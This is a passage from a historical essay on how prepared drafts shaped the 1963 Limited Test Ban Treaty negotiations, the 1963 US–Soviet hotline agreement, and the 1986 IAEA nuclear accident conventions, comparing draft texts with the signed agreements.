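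Gromyko also noticed that the phrase "territorial or high seas" did not clearly cover inland waters, although the Western drafters had meant to ban tests in lakes. Harriman and Hailsham accepted the Soviet wording, and the signed treaty forbids explosions "underwater, including territorial waters or high seas".

A larger change came from dropping Article II. Hailsham pointed out that the Soviet draft, which banned only weapons tests, would have allowed the peaceful explosions Gromyko wanted to ban. Harriman said that if the exception for peaceful explosions went, Article I would have to cover every nuclear explosion, so the committee added the words "any other nuclear explosion" to it. Late in the talks, officials in Washington saw that someone could read these words as a ban on using nuclear weapons in war. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*,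 Kennedy wanted to be able to tell the Senate that the delegation had discussed the point with the Russians. In *Telegram From the Department of State*, Rusk told Harriman to settle it informally by getting Gromyko to leave unchallenged a remark that the treaty and self-defence were different subjects. Harriman had already reported that his delegation had seen the problem and found no wording that avoided it.

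The departments had reviewed the rest of Article I for months, but nobody had done the same for this phrase. American lawyers had to explain it afterwards. Schwelb (1964), in *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law*, bases his reading of it on a Senate report and on opinions from the State and Defense Departments.

### Peaceful explosions traded for a way out

The exception in Article II allowed a peaceful explosion if all the original parties agreed, or under a more complicated formula that the Americans had not yet put forward. American engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear charges. Gromyko replied that the treaty did not ban underground explosions anyway, and that a second exception would make the agreement look weaker to the public. Hailsham doubted the first point because a big excavation would vent debris.

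On 17 July Harriman told Gromyko that the withdrawal clause mattered more than the exception, which he could probably drop in return for it. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Washington still asked him to try for the half of the exception that required unanimous agreement, because that would help in Congress. Two days later he gave up the whole article.

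The withdrawal clause took longer to negotiate than anything else in the treaty. Gromyko argued that a sovereign state could always leave, and that saying so in the treaty would spoil its effect on public opinion. Hailsham had some sympathy, and compared the clause to discussing divorce while getting married. But the Soviet Union had already said that French tests might make it reconsider, and the United States had said the same of Chinese tests. Hailsham thought it better to put such doubts into the treaty than to leave them as private understandings that an opposition in Parliament could attack. Harriman argued that without a clause, the US Senate would write its own reservations, some of which the Soviet government would like even less.

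The wording then changed almost daily.

On 17 July Harriman produced a new American text and suggested calling it a "duration" clause. It began with a statement that the parties expected the treaty to last indefinitely. A party could reconsider if another party broke the treaty, or if any other state did what the treaty forbade. It would have to consult the others and give at least 60 days' notice, which it could give only between 60 and 120 days after the event. Gromyko said the substance had not changed.

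The State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18* records that the next day he read out a Soviet clause giving each state a sovereign right to leave in "extraordinary circumstances", with no mention of violators. Harriman found it interesting at first sight, but Washington's guidance, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State*, called the result a "totally illusory" arrangement that a party could cancel on 90 days' notice for any reason.

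On 19 July Harriman therefore insisted that only a nuclear explosion could justify leaving the treaty. The State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* reports that he hinted the talks might break down over this, and that Gromyko protested that negotiators should meet halfway. When asked whether any reference to a nuclear event would be objectionable, Gromyko answered, "Yes, indeed!" But on 20 July he proposed a phrase tying the extraordinary circumstances to the contents of the treaty. Senior officials who met in Washington on 21 July thought the negotiations were reasonably satisfactory, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963).

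The negotiators settled the wording of the withdrawal clause on 22 July. Harriman proposed to leave the Russian text alone and change the English, replacing "contents" with "subject matter" and "extraordinary circumstances" with "extraordinary events". The State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22* reports that Gromyko agreed. The change gave the Americans the link to nuclear testing they wanted, in a clause that the Soviet side could accept because it accused nobody. The notice period went from 60 days to three months. The 1962 draft contributed the demand for a clause and for advance notice, but hardly any of the words. Five years later the Non-Proliferation Treaty reused the Moscow formula, improvised in under a week, almost unchanged.

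### Amendment and signature

Gromyko had accepted at once that each of the three original parties could block an amendment. The disagreement was over how many of the other parties must approve one. The Western draft required two thirds. On 18 July, while Article II was still on offer as a trade, Harriman and Fisher wrote that they would ask for a simple majority instead, to make it easier to amend the treaty later to allow peaceful explosions. *Telegram 224 from Moscow, July 19* reports that the Soviet members of the drafting committee refused. On 22 July Harriman put on record that any party could propose an amendment on peaceful explosions, and Gromyko agreed to consider such a request without committing himself. Gromyko then asked which majority the Americans preferred, and accepted a simple one. The treaty no longer included the exception for peaceful explosions, but an amendment could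 still restore it.

Gromyko also offered Moscow as the place of signature and the Soviet government as depositary, the office that receives ratifications and keeps the original. Harriman suggested the United Nations, a neutral country or all three governments as depositary instead, and the Soviet side accepted joint depositaries. This solved a practical difficulty, because the three governments did not recognise the same regimes in Germany and China. With three depositaries, a regime could sign in any of the three capitals where the government would accept its signature. Schwelb lists East Germany among those that signed only in Moscow, and the Nationalist government of China among those that signed only in Washington.

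The treaty nearly fell through on 25 July, the last day of the talks, over letters that Harriman and Gromyko exchanged about unrecognised regimes. In *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25*, Harriman says he asked Gromyko to take his letter back because it would lose votes in the Senate. According to the list of documents in the State Department's *July 1963*, they settled for an oral understanding. The Americans were ready to initial the treaty after a telephone call to the White House.

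### What survived of the draft

The table shows what became of each part of the Western draft in the signed treaty. Dean, who had submitted the draft in Geneva, made a similar comparison for the Senate hearings in August 1963.

| Subject | Draft of 27 August 1962 | Mid-July 1963 | Signed treaty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Western text | Soviet text with American amendments | Close to the Soviet text, with the goal of ending all tests | Largely replaced |
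| Kind of explosion (Article I) | Weapons tests | Weapons tests and any other nuclear explosion | The same | Widened |
| Places (Article I) | Atmosphere, above it, at sea | Outer space added | All water included | Kept, reworded |
| Debris across a border (Article I) | Forbidden | The same | The same, with a sentence on a future comprehensive ban | Kept; the sentence is new |
| Helping others to test (Article I) | Forbidden | The same | The same | Kept |
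| Peaceful explosions (Article II) | Allowed on conditions | In brackets | No exception | Dropped |
| Withdrawal (Article III) | Conference of the parties, 60 days' notice | Consultation, 60 days' notice, after a breach or an outsider's test | "Extraordinary events", three months' notice | Rewritten |
| Amendment (Article IV) | All original parties and two thirds | Veto agreed, majority disputed | All original parties and a simple majority | Veto kept, majority changed |
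| Signature and ratification (Article V) | In force after ratification | Accepted; depositary open | The same, with three depositaries | Kept, completed |
| Authentic texts (Article VI) | Included | No Soviet objection | English and Russian | Kept |

The negotiators kept the substance of four of the 1962 draft's six articles, dropped one, and kept little more than the purpose of another. They spent most of their time on the text discussing the two articles that the Soviet side had refused on the first afternoon. By 22 July they had agreed on almost all of the text, and they spent the remaining three days mainly on France, the non-aggression pact, the communiqué and the unrecognised regimes.

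The negotiators agreed on some clauses faster than others, but this is limited evidence of how much good drafting helped. Gromyko may have accepted the debris clause within hours because it was well drafted, or because the Soviet government had no objection to it, in which case he would have accepted any reasonable wording.

### Two texts that did not become treaties

The comprehensive draft of August 1962 is a better comparison for the partial draft because the same officials wrote both and the same departments cleared them. According to the United Nations record, Dean also told the Geneva subcommittee that the United States would sign either one. In Moscow, the negotiators discussed the comprehensive draft for only part of one conversation. Khrushchev withdrew his December offer of two or three inspections, and Harriman reported that there was "obviously no use arguing point". He and Hailsham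 said that their governments still preferred a comprehensive ban, then moved on to the partial draft.

Only one of the two 1962 drafts, the limited test ban, led to a treaty. This is strong evidence that a prepared text does not produce an agreement by itself. The drafts were not quite equally ready, since the comprehensive one left the number of inspections blank. But better drafting could not have filled that blank, because by July 1963 Khrushchev would not accept any inspections.

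There was also a text for the non-aggression pact, which the Soviet government badly wanted. The Soviet bloc had been proposing such a pact since the 1950s, and Gromyko raised it at nearly every session. On 18 July he asked for the pact and the test ban to be signed at the same time, and on the 19th he called the pact the main difficulty in the negotiations. Harriman answered that he had come to discuss a test ban and had no authority to bargain for NATO's other members. The Western side had also raised free access to West Berlin in connection with the pact, which Gromyko rejected as a different subject.

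The Soviet side got only a paragraph in the communiqué about a non-aggression pact. According to Harriman in *Telegram 295 from Moscow, July 23*, Washington wanted even that to be general, partly because of the French president, Charles de Gaulle. In the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963), the three governments promise to inform their allies and consult them about continuing the discussion "with the purpose of achieving agreement satisfactory to all participants". No pact followed. Harriman had correctly judged on the first day that Khrushchev would sign the test ban without one.

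Comparing the Soviet pact with the test ban cannot isolate what drafting contributes, because the pact also touched the German question and would have needed the agreement of more than a dozen allies. But the comparison does show that consultation was the part of the 1962 preparation that counted in Moscow. By July 1963 the American departments and the British had already agreed on what a partial ban should contain, and leading senators had been hearing about it for a year. Nobody in the West had done that work for the Soviet pact, and Harriman said on 16 July that his delegation had not even studied the draft.

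### The draft or the Soviet change of position

Some accounts credit the earlier work for the short conference. A Salem Press reference book, for example, links the ten days in Moscow to the parties' earlier agreement on mechanisms. The telegrams partly support this. The negotiators needed only a morning for Article I, and Gromyko asked the Western side to appreciate that he was accepting some of its provisions almost unchanged. Washington took about a day to respond to the Soviet withdrawal clause, which would have been difficult if the departments had still been arguing about whether they wanted a partial ban.

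The Soviet government rejected the Western draft within days of seeing it in August 1962. The text barely changed between then and July 1963, so it cannot explain why the Soviet answer did. Khrushchev, however, had stopped insisting on a moratorium on underground tests. Without the Western draft, the delegations could have started from his own short draft of November 1961, though they would have had to add clauses on debris and withdrawal. The withdrawal clause took four days to write once the Soviet side had offered its own wording, which suggests that the talks might have lasted several weeks instead of ten days. The Western draft saved more time in Washington and London, where settling the position had taken from the spring to the end of August 1962. Determined leaders could have settled it faster, but probably not in the time between Khrushchev's speech on 2 July 1963 and the opening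 of the talks on 15 July.

If I had to separate their roles, I would say roughly that the Soviet decision made a treaty possible in 1963, and that the 1962 draft allowed the negotiators to finish it as early as July.

It is less clear why Khrushchev changed his mind. *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty signed* (HISTORY.com, 2009) follows the common view that the Cuban crisis gave the talks their main impetus. The National Security Archive (2003) presents the treaty as the result of years of effort on a comprehensive ban. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) ties it to Germany, because a test ban that West Germany joined would help keep that country from building its own bomb, which mattered greatly to Moscow.

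The crisis probably made both leaders readier to deal with each other. Khrushchev offered inspections less than two months after it, and according to the State Department, he told Harriman on 26 July that Kennedy's June speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt. But the inspections offer produced no agreement, and he had withdrawn it by the time the treaty was made. The crisis of October 1962 does not easily explain a concession in July 1963 unless something else happened in between.

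Harriman suggested in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign, so that China would stand alone in refusing a measure popular in Africa and Asia. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, had described to him how the pressure of "all 130 countries" might work. Harriman warned that the theory was still too vague to guide his tactics. The missile crisis could also have played a part, since Chinese leaders had attacked Khrushchev for backing down over Cuba, which worsened the Soviet quarrel with China. But Harriman did not mention Cuba when he tried to explain to Washington why Khrushchev wanted a test ban at that moment.

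## The hotline: from proposals of 1958 to the memorandum of June 1963

On 20 June 1963, before Harriman arrived in Moscow, American and Soviet delegates in Geneva signed an agreement to set up a direct communications link between their governments, which soon became known as the hotline. Like the test ban, it came within a year of the Cuban crisis, and writers trace it back to 1958. But officials had prepared much less in advance for the hotline than for the test ban, and nobody had written a draft treaty.

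### The Surprise Attack Conference

In the 1950s the US and Soviet governments each feared that the other would strike first, or would mistake an accident for an attack and strike back. In 1954 the Soviet government became the first to propose specific safeguards against surprise attack, according to the introduction later printed with the hotline agreement, the US–Soviet *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963). At the West's suggestion, experts from ten countries met in Geneva on 10 November 1958 to discuss the problem, less than three months after the conference on detecting nuclear tests.

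The Western governments had sent people to establish how well radar, aerial photography and observers on the ground could detect preparations for an attack. The Soviet delegation wanted to discuss which forces to remove, and would consider observers and photography only together with cuts in foreign troops and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany. The two sides never agreed on an agenda, and the conference broke up on 18 December.

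The test ban experts had succeeded that summer partly because both sides accepted that the question was how to detect an explosion, but the surprise attack experts had no such common question. The lawyer Charles Coolidge directed a joint study for the State and Defense Departments that cited the failed conference as evidence that surprise attack and accidental war did "not lend themselves readily to separate negotiations". The hotline, however, succeeded only after the Americans had separated it from everything else.

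### Who first proposed a direct line

*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) reports that the idea of a hotline was raised without success as early as 1958, and some accounts connect it with the Geneva conference. The memorandum's introduction doesn't support that connection. It describes the conference without mentioning a link, and the first communications measure it lists dates from September 1961.

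Other accounts credit the economist Thomas Schelling with proposing a hotline in 1958. His writings from 1960 show his interest in the subject. Schelling (2005), an essay first published that year, calls for "military collaboration with potential enemies" to make war less likely or less violent. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, written in September 1960, he complained that accidental war should not be left to novelists. One of those novelists, Peter George, had featured a direct telephone line in *Red Alert* (1958), and Schelling later credited the book with making governments more aware of the need for one.

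Thacher (1990), in *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers*, dates Schelling's own proposal to 1961, when Schelling was working for the Defense Department. By this account, Schelling took the idea to Henry Owen, a State Department planner, who persuaded Gerard Smith, the head of the policy planning staff. The date or the sequence is probably wrong, because Smith held that post under Eisenhower and left it early in 1961. Either way, the account is weak evidence for the 1958 date.

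The idea appears in Coolidge's study, an official document. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates sent comments on the study to Secretary of State Christian Herter in *Letter From Gates to Herter*. The letter is undated, but the study mentions a United Nations resolution of 30 November 1959, and an attached press statement refers to a conference planned for mid-March 1960. Coolidge's group worried that missiles left little time for a decision and, unlike bombers, could not be called back. It suggested that each country station senior officers in the other's capital, with direct lines home, to check ambiguous incidents such as an accidental nuclear explosion. It added that "the ultimate might be a 'purple telephone'" between the Soviet premier and the American president.

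The group added that such arrangements should be set up before tension arose. But it gave the subject barely a page, left it out of the measures it recommended for immediate negotiation, and thought it would not be useful to say more until Americans had explored the idea with the Soviets.

The best-known early proposal came on 20 March 1960, when Jess Gorkin, the editor of the magazine *Parade*, published an open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev asking for a direct telephone line, open day and night, with interpreters standing by. According to Thacher, thousands of readers joined Gorkin's letter-writing campaign, and Kennedy, Richard Nixon and Khrushchev publicly supported the idea.

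The leaders' support was not enough to move the hotline forward. State Department officials disliked the idea of a president talking to the Soviet leader behind their backs, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks. In a paper that uses intelligence from 1959 and 1960, CIA analysts thought Khrushchev would probably welcome a link for the prestige, but expected him to misuse it, for example by calling every time an American reconnaissance plane flew near the Soviet Union. They doubted that he had such a line even to Mao Zedong, and expected the Chinese to be suspicious. Another version of the paper shows that the CIA also worried about how allies would react, especially the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer.

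The idea next appeared in much larger disarmament plans. On 25 September 1961 Kennedy presented a disarmament programme to the United Nations that included an international commission to study, among other risks, "failure of communication". The American outline of a disarmament treaty, submitted in Geneva on 18 April 1962, called for "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the UN secretary-general. The Soviet draft of 15 March had nothing on the subject, but on 16 July the Soviet delegation added provisions for improved communications, exchanges of military missions and advance notice of large troop movements.

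Three months before the Cuban crisis, both governments had proposed a communications link in writing. Neither text specified what the link should consist of. The Soviet government would accept its own version only as part of a programme for general and complete disarmament, which had no prospect of adoption.

### Slow letters in October 1962

During the crisis Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged letters through their embassies. Staff had to deliver, translate and encode each letter, send it by commercial telegraph, and decode it at the other end. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October, in which he suggested a way out, reached the American embassy in Moscow in the late afternoon, when it was morning in Washington, but Kennedy's advisers did not have the whole text until that evening. According to *In Case of Emergency the Washington-Moscow Hotline Turns 50*, on HISTORY.com, the letter was 3,000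 words long and took more than twelve hours to receive and translate.

Moscow radio broadcast a second letter with stiffer terms the next morning, before Kennedy had answered the first. His advisers had to guess which letter represented Soviet policy. A faster line would have given Kennedy a chance to reply before Khrushchev raised his terms, or to ask him what had changed. On 28 October the Soviet government again used public radio to announce that it was withdrawing the missiles, because a broadcast would reach Washington sooner than a diplomatic message.

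The teleprinters installed in 1963 ran at 66 words a minute, so a letter of 3,000 words would have taken about 45 minutes to send. Translation would have added to that, but the recipients could have started it as the text came in.

The hotline, unlike the test ban, was therefore closely connected to the crisis. The leaders had experienced the lack of a fast line themselves, and officials in either capital who had thought one unnecessary had lost their best argument.

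### From the working paper to the memorandum

On 12 December 1962, 45 days after the crisis ended, the American delegation in Geneva submitted a working paper on reducing the risk of war "Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication". It proposed communications links between major capitals and several measures for watching military movements. Governments could now adopt these measures together or one at a time, without waiting for general disarmament, which was the important change from April.

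The Americans wrote little more than a paragraph about the link itself. They did not think it necessary or desirable to list in advance all the situations in which leaders might use it. In general, they wrote, the parties should keep it for emergencies, such as a military crisis that threatened one of them and was moving too fast for normal diplomacy. They did not discuss equipment, routes, languages, codes or costs.

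The Soviet government took 114 days to answer, and the Geneva committee was in recess for about half of that time. When the committee reconvened on 12 February 1963, the Soviet delegation instead proposed a declaration that, in the words of the United Nations record, renounced the use of foreign territory for strategic weapons. The Soviet government accepted the communications link on 5 April.

The work then went quickly. Thacher counts nineteen negotiating sessions between 6 May and 20 June. Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin, the acting heads of the two delegations, then signed a memorandum of understanding, which needed no Senate vote and entered into force the same day. In his statement of 20 June (1963), Kennedy called it "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that more encompassing measures would follow. By most accounts the link began operating on 30 August, 71 days after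 the signing.

### What the annex had to settle

The memorandum proper is a few sentences long. The two governments agree to establish the link "as soon as technically feasible", and each promises to keep its own end working and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The annex contains nearly everything the negotiators had to work out in May and June.

The negotiators first had to choose between speech and writing. Gorkin had imagined a telephone, and films later showed a red one, but they chose teleprinters, which print a typed message at the other end. In The World's *US-Russia hotline celebrates 50th anniversary* (2013), Jack Matlock, a former American ambassador in Moscow, explains that putting something in writing "tends to take some of the emotion out of it". It also reduces the risk that an interpreter working under pressure will mistranslate a phrase.

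Messages were to travel by a cable circuit from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier was to carry technical messages between the operators, and all other messages if the cable failed. Both circuits were duplex, meaning they could carry traffic in both directions at once. The annex required equipment at each end that could switch quickly from cable to radio.

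Each side would write in its own language and leave translation to the recipient, so Washington needed machines that could print Russian and Moscow needed machines that could print English. Each government supplied the other with four sets of equipment free of charge, along with tools, instructions and a year's supply of spare parts.

Encryption was more delicate, because a government that supplies a cipher machine may reveal how it protects its own secrets. The Americans supplied four sets of encoding equipment, and the Soviet government paid for them. The machines used "keying tapes", and the receiving end needed the right one to read a message. Each government prepared the tapes for its own outgoing messages. The Soviet embassy in Washington passed the American tapes to the terminal in Moscow, and the American embassy in Moscow passed the Soviet tapes to the terminal in Washington. Because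 secrecy depended on the tapes, the two governments could use the same equipment without showing each other their national ciphers.

The negotiators also agreed that the United States would pay for the cable from Washington to London, the Soviet Union would pay for the stretch from Moscow to Helsinki, and the two would split the cost between London and Helsinki equally. Each side would pay for the messages it sent over the radio circuit. The annex left later technical changes to agencies that each government would name, so that engineers could improve the link without new negotiations between diplomats.

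The hotline required no new technology. The parties leased existing circuits, and the annex took its technical standards from the recommendations of the international telegraph and radio committees. Engineers had developed those standards over many years for commercial reasons, and their work probably saved more time than anything the disarmament delegations had written.

Without technical groundwork already in place, the first upgrade took more than six years from signature to operation, even though relations between the two governments were better in 1971 than in 1963. They agreed on 30 September 1971 to add satellite circuits, partly because cables through other countries were easy to break. In 1965 a Danish bulldozer driver had reportedly cut the line near Copenhagen. The new circuits needed ground stations that did not yet exist, then almost four years of tests, and they went into service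 in January 1978.

The negotiators also saved time by setting no rules about what leaders could say on the link, which the memorandum says is "for use in time of emergency". During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the American and Soviet leaders exchanged twenty messages. Miller describes how President Lyndon Johnson used the link to reassure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and how Kosygin used it to warn of a "grave catastrophe". His warning was a milder form of what the CIA analysts had feared. Rules against threats would have been hard to write and impossible to enforce, and the talks might still have been stuck on them when the test ban negotiators met in Moscow.

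### What became of the other measures

The American working paper also proposed advance notice of major military movements, ground observation posts and exchanges of military missions. All these measures had the same authors, reached the same committee on the same day, and followed the same crisis. They therefore provide a better test than most of how much a crisis can help a prepared proposal.

The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament returned to these proposals on 16 August 1963, eleven days after the three powers signed the test ban. Its *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Fifty-Second Meeting* (1963) shows that Stelle still hoped for agreement on the military missions and was more hopeful about the observation posts, because the Soviet government had recently shown renewed interest in them. The Americans wanted to place observers at certain ports, railway stations and road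 junctions, and perhaps at some airfields. They would have preferred to add aerial observation, mobile teams, overlapping radars and advance notice of troop movements, but Stelle said they would accept the posts alone.

He also asked whether the Soviet government still insisted on its earlier conditions of troop reductions in certain areas and a zone without nuclear weapons. Essentially the same conditions had deadlocked the 1958 conference. Tsarapkin began his reply by pressing for the non-aggression pact and for a freeze or cut in military budgets.

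The Soviet government did not refuse the American measures outright in 1963, but it continued to tie them to other demands. It had proposed two of them itself the year before. The table shows when governments eventually adopted the measures.

| Measure in the working paper | Position in 1963 | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Direct communications link | Accepted on 5 April | In operation from 30 August 1963 |
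| Advance notice of major movements and manoeuvres | No agreement; the Soviet version of 1962 came with a ban on joint manoeuvres | Helsinki Final Act, 1975, for large manoeuvres in Europe; stricter rules in Stockholm, 1986 |
| Ground observation posts | Tied to troop cuts and a nuclear-free zone | No standing East–West network; short inspections of military activities from 1986 |
| Exchange of military missions | No agreement | No general exchange during the Cold War; a NATO liaison mission worked in Moscow from 2002 to 2021 |
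| Aerial observation, as an optional addition | No agreement | Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 |

Other governments kept discussing these proposals. NATO's *List of Issues for Possible Negotiation with the East* (1969) still includes observation posts and advance notice of manoeuvres. According to a later NATO paper, such measures were discussed in two sets of talks in the 1970s, one on European security and the other on reducing forces in central Europe. The first produced the Helsinki Final Act, and the second ended in 1989 without a treaty.

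The hotline came first, although on paper it was no better prepared than the observation posts. Officials had worked harder on the posts, which the experts had discussed in 1958 and for which Washington had a separate negotiating position. The U.S. government's *Draft U.S. Position Paper on the Establishment of Observation Posts*, written after April 1962, recommends posts in parts of Europe, the United States and the Soviet Union as a measure that the parties could adopt before any general disarmament.

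Observation posts were also relevant to the Cuban crisis, because the Soviet Union had sent its missiles by ship and foreign observers at the right ports might have noticed. But the Soviet government disliked the posts for that reason, since they would have reduced the secrecy it regarded as a military advantage. A teleprinter in the Kremlin revealed nothing about Soviet forces. The link also cost little and required no promises that either side would have to verify. In this respect it is the closest Cold War precedent for the AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in 2026.

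### How much was ready

Before the crisis, the groundwork for the hotline was an idea that had circulated in Washington since at least early 1960 and a few words in each side's disarmament plan. The December working paper added the American terms for using the hotline. This was almost nothing compared with the groundwork for the test ban. There was no negotiated text, or even a one-sided draft for the Soviet delegation to accept or reject.

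The two governments still signed the memorandum less than eight months, or 235 days, after the crisis ended. The Americans took 45 days to get their working paper to Geneva, the Soviet government took another 114 to accept the idea, and the detailed talks opened 31 days later. Negotiators spent the last 45 days writing the memorandum and its annex. A complete draft on the first day might have saved most of those last six weeks, though the negotiators would still have had to check each other's equipment and argue about costs. It is not clear that a draft would have brought the Soviet answer forward from April.

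The hotline counts against the claim that a fast agreement needs a prepared text, at least when the subject is small and technical and both sides want the same thing. It fits better with Kingdon's idea of softening, since people in both governments had heard the proposal before they needed it. Stelle and Tsarapkin also had a committee already in session, so they could discuss the American paper without first arranging a conference, which might have taken the spring of 1963.

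## The nuclear accident conventions of 1986: guidelines turned into treaties after Chernobyl

Five months after the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986, governments adopted two nuclear safety conventions. One obliges a country to warn others of a nuclear accident that may affect them, and the other sets the terms on which countries help each other after an accident. Neither limits weapons, but they belong in this comparison because their drafters started from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental agency for civilian nuclear energy in Vienna, had published in 1984 and 1985. The hotline negotiators of 1963 had nothing comparable. The guidelines can be compared directly with the treaties, and the minutes of the last drafting meeting record the experts' remaining disagreements.

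### Voluntary rules after Three Mile Island

The IAEA had worked on accident assistance for decades. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* begins with a 1959 plan for arranging help to member states after a radiation accident. In 1963 the agency signed an assistance agreement with Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, and in 1967 it circulated model agreements for other countries to copy. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1986), the Nordic agreement was still the only one the agency had concluded with its members in 1986, although European neighbours had signed several among themselves since 1977.

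In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. An undated account, *The IAEA Emergency Response System*, credits this accident with prompting the agency to write guidelines, but the guidelines took several years. According to minutes printed in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the United States expert recalled in 1986 that his country had put forward a proposal in 1981, and added that the international community had not been ready to adopt conventions until Chernobyl.

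In the early 1980s, governments would accept only advice. In February 1982 the IAEA's Board of Governors, its executive body, asked for a study of mutual assistance. Experts from about thirty countries, including the Soviet Union, met for five days that summer. They recommended a single set of provisions that neighbours could use as a model for their own agreements, or that two governments could adopt on the spot during an emergency. A second group wrote the provisions in five days in April 1983, and the agency published them in January 1984 as information circular INFCIRC/310, *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident*. A third group, again with Soviet participation, met in May 1984 to consider which accidents a country should report. The agency published its recommendations in January 1985 as INFCIRC/321, *Guidelines on Reportable Events,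 Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*.

The Soviet government had therefore helped to write non-binding rules for reporting accidents about two years before Chernobyl, which it took nearly three days to disclose. Under the rules' most practical test, a country was to alert its neighbour if the emergency planning zone around a plant, the area for which the authorities prepare protective measures, extended across the border. This test fitted Chernobyl badly because the plant is hundreds of kilometres from the nearest country outside the Soviet Union. A broader definition in the guidelines, which covered any release that might cross a border, would have applied.

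### From the accident to the signing

In early May, Australia proposed that governments negotiate agreements on both subjects, and West Germany pressed for special sessions of the IAEA's governing bodies. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international system for the safe development of nuclear power. On 21 May, 25 days after the accident, the Board asked the agency's director general, Hans Blix, to convene government experts. According to the IAEA Bulletin, the experts were to draft two agreements urgently, taking account of the two circulars.

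The agency's secretariat had two months to write working drafts. Experts from 62 countries then met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, split into three working groups, and approved both texts by consensus on the last afternoon. The Australian expert called the secretariat's drafts invaluable. The Chilean expert thought the final versions were more comprehensive than the drafts and better reflected the delegations' interests.

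The IAEA's General Conference, made up of all member states, adopted the conventions at a special session on 26 September. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed them the same day, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents*.

The notification convention entered into force on 27 October, six months after the accident. It took effect this quickly because the drafters required only that three countries agree to be bound, which a country could do simply by signing, and that thirty days then pass. The Argentine expert complained that under this rule silence could create obligations, and he found the small number of countries required a worrying sign of the interests behind the treaty. The assistance convention had the same rule but did not enter into force until 26 February 1987, probably because many countries had to pass legislation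 first. The General Conference's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986) asked signatories to apply both conventions provisionally in the meantime.

### What the drafters took from the guidelines

The table compares the main provisions of the two circulars with those of the conventions.

| Subject | Guidelines, 1984 and 1985 | Conventions, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Which accidents to report | A release that has crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | Almost the same definition, for a list of facilities and activities |
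| Whom to tell | Neighbouring countries | Any country that may be affected, and the IAEA |
| What to report | Facility, time, nature and likely course of the accident; the release; weather and water conditions; protective measures; measurements | The same items, with the cause and the release's expected behaviour over time |
| Contact points | On call 24 hours a day | Available continuously |
| Who directs foreign helpers | The country that asked for help, while the team's own leader keeps immediate control | The same |
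| Who pays | The country that asked, unless both agree otherwise | The helpers may charge or not, after considering matters such as the needs of developing countries |
| Damage caused by the helpers | The country that asked takes on the claims | The same, but a country may opt out |
| Disputes | Negotiation, then arbitration | Negotiation, then arbitration or the International Court of Justice; a country may opt out |

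Much of the drafters' work was changing "should" to "shall". They left "should" in a few places, either by oversight or by choice. For example, under the article on directing foreign helpers, the assisting country "should" name the person in charge of its team, as in the 1984 guidelines.

The table also shows the opt-outs that came with making the rules binding. The guidelines needed none, because a government could ignore any part it disliked. Once the same rules became obligations, governments wanted to be able to opt out of those that affected their courts and public finances. The assistance convention lets a country decline the articles on immunity for foreign personnel, claims for damage and compulsory settlement of disputes. France reserved the right at the final meeting to opt out of all three.

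The experts had to write the IAEA's own part largely from scratch, because the reporting guidelines had been designed for two neighbouring countries contacting each other directly. Under the convention, the agency also receives the warning and passes it on to its members and to other countries that may be affected. Under the guidelines, recipients were supposed to keep everything confidential, but the convention lets them use the information freely unless the sender has given it in confidence. The Argentine expert said that this clause began as a promise to use the information to protect people's health and not for political or commercial ends.

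The drafters of the convention copied the phrase "radiological safety significance" from the guidelines, and neither text defines how much radioactivity that is. The vagueness did little harm in the voluntary guidelines, since neighbouring countries could set a number in their own agreement, but it caused trouble in the convention, where the phrase determines when the duty to report begins. The Swiss expert pointed out that European governments had just interpreted the same international radiation limits in very different ways after Chernobyl. His Dutch colleague objected that the country where the accident happened would judge both how serious it was and whether it would reach other countries.

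Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed a firmer test, under which a country would have to report any accident that led it to take emergency measures for its own population, whether or not radioactivity was likely to cross a border. Some experts replied that the Board had not asked for this, and the meeting left it out. Boris Shcherbina, the Soviet deputy premier who led the government's inquiry into the accident, told the special session that the delay in April occurred because officials failed to grasp the accident's scale and to realise that contamination would leave the country. If that was true, the convention might not have shortened the delay by much, because the same officials would still have had to judge whether contamination was likely to cross a border. When reporters asked Blix what difference the convention would have made, he answered that "there is a difference between guidelines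 and an obligation".

### Accidents with nuclear weapons

The guidelines did not help the experts with the most disputed question of the summer, whether countries had to report accidents with nuclear weapons. INFCIRC/321 assumed an accident at a facility with an operator and an emergency plan. France had gone further in agreements with Switzerland in 1979 and West Germany in 1981. These covered any event that could have radiological effects across the border, but exempted information kept secret for military reasons.

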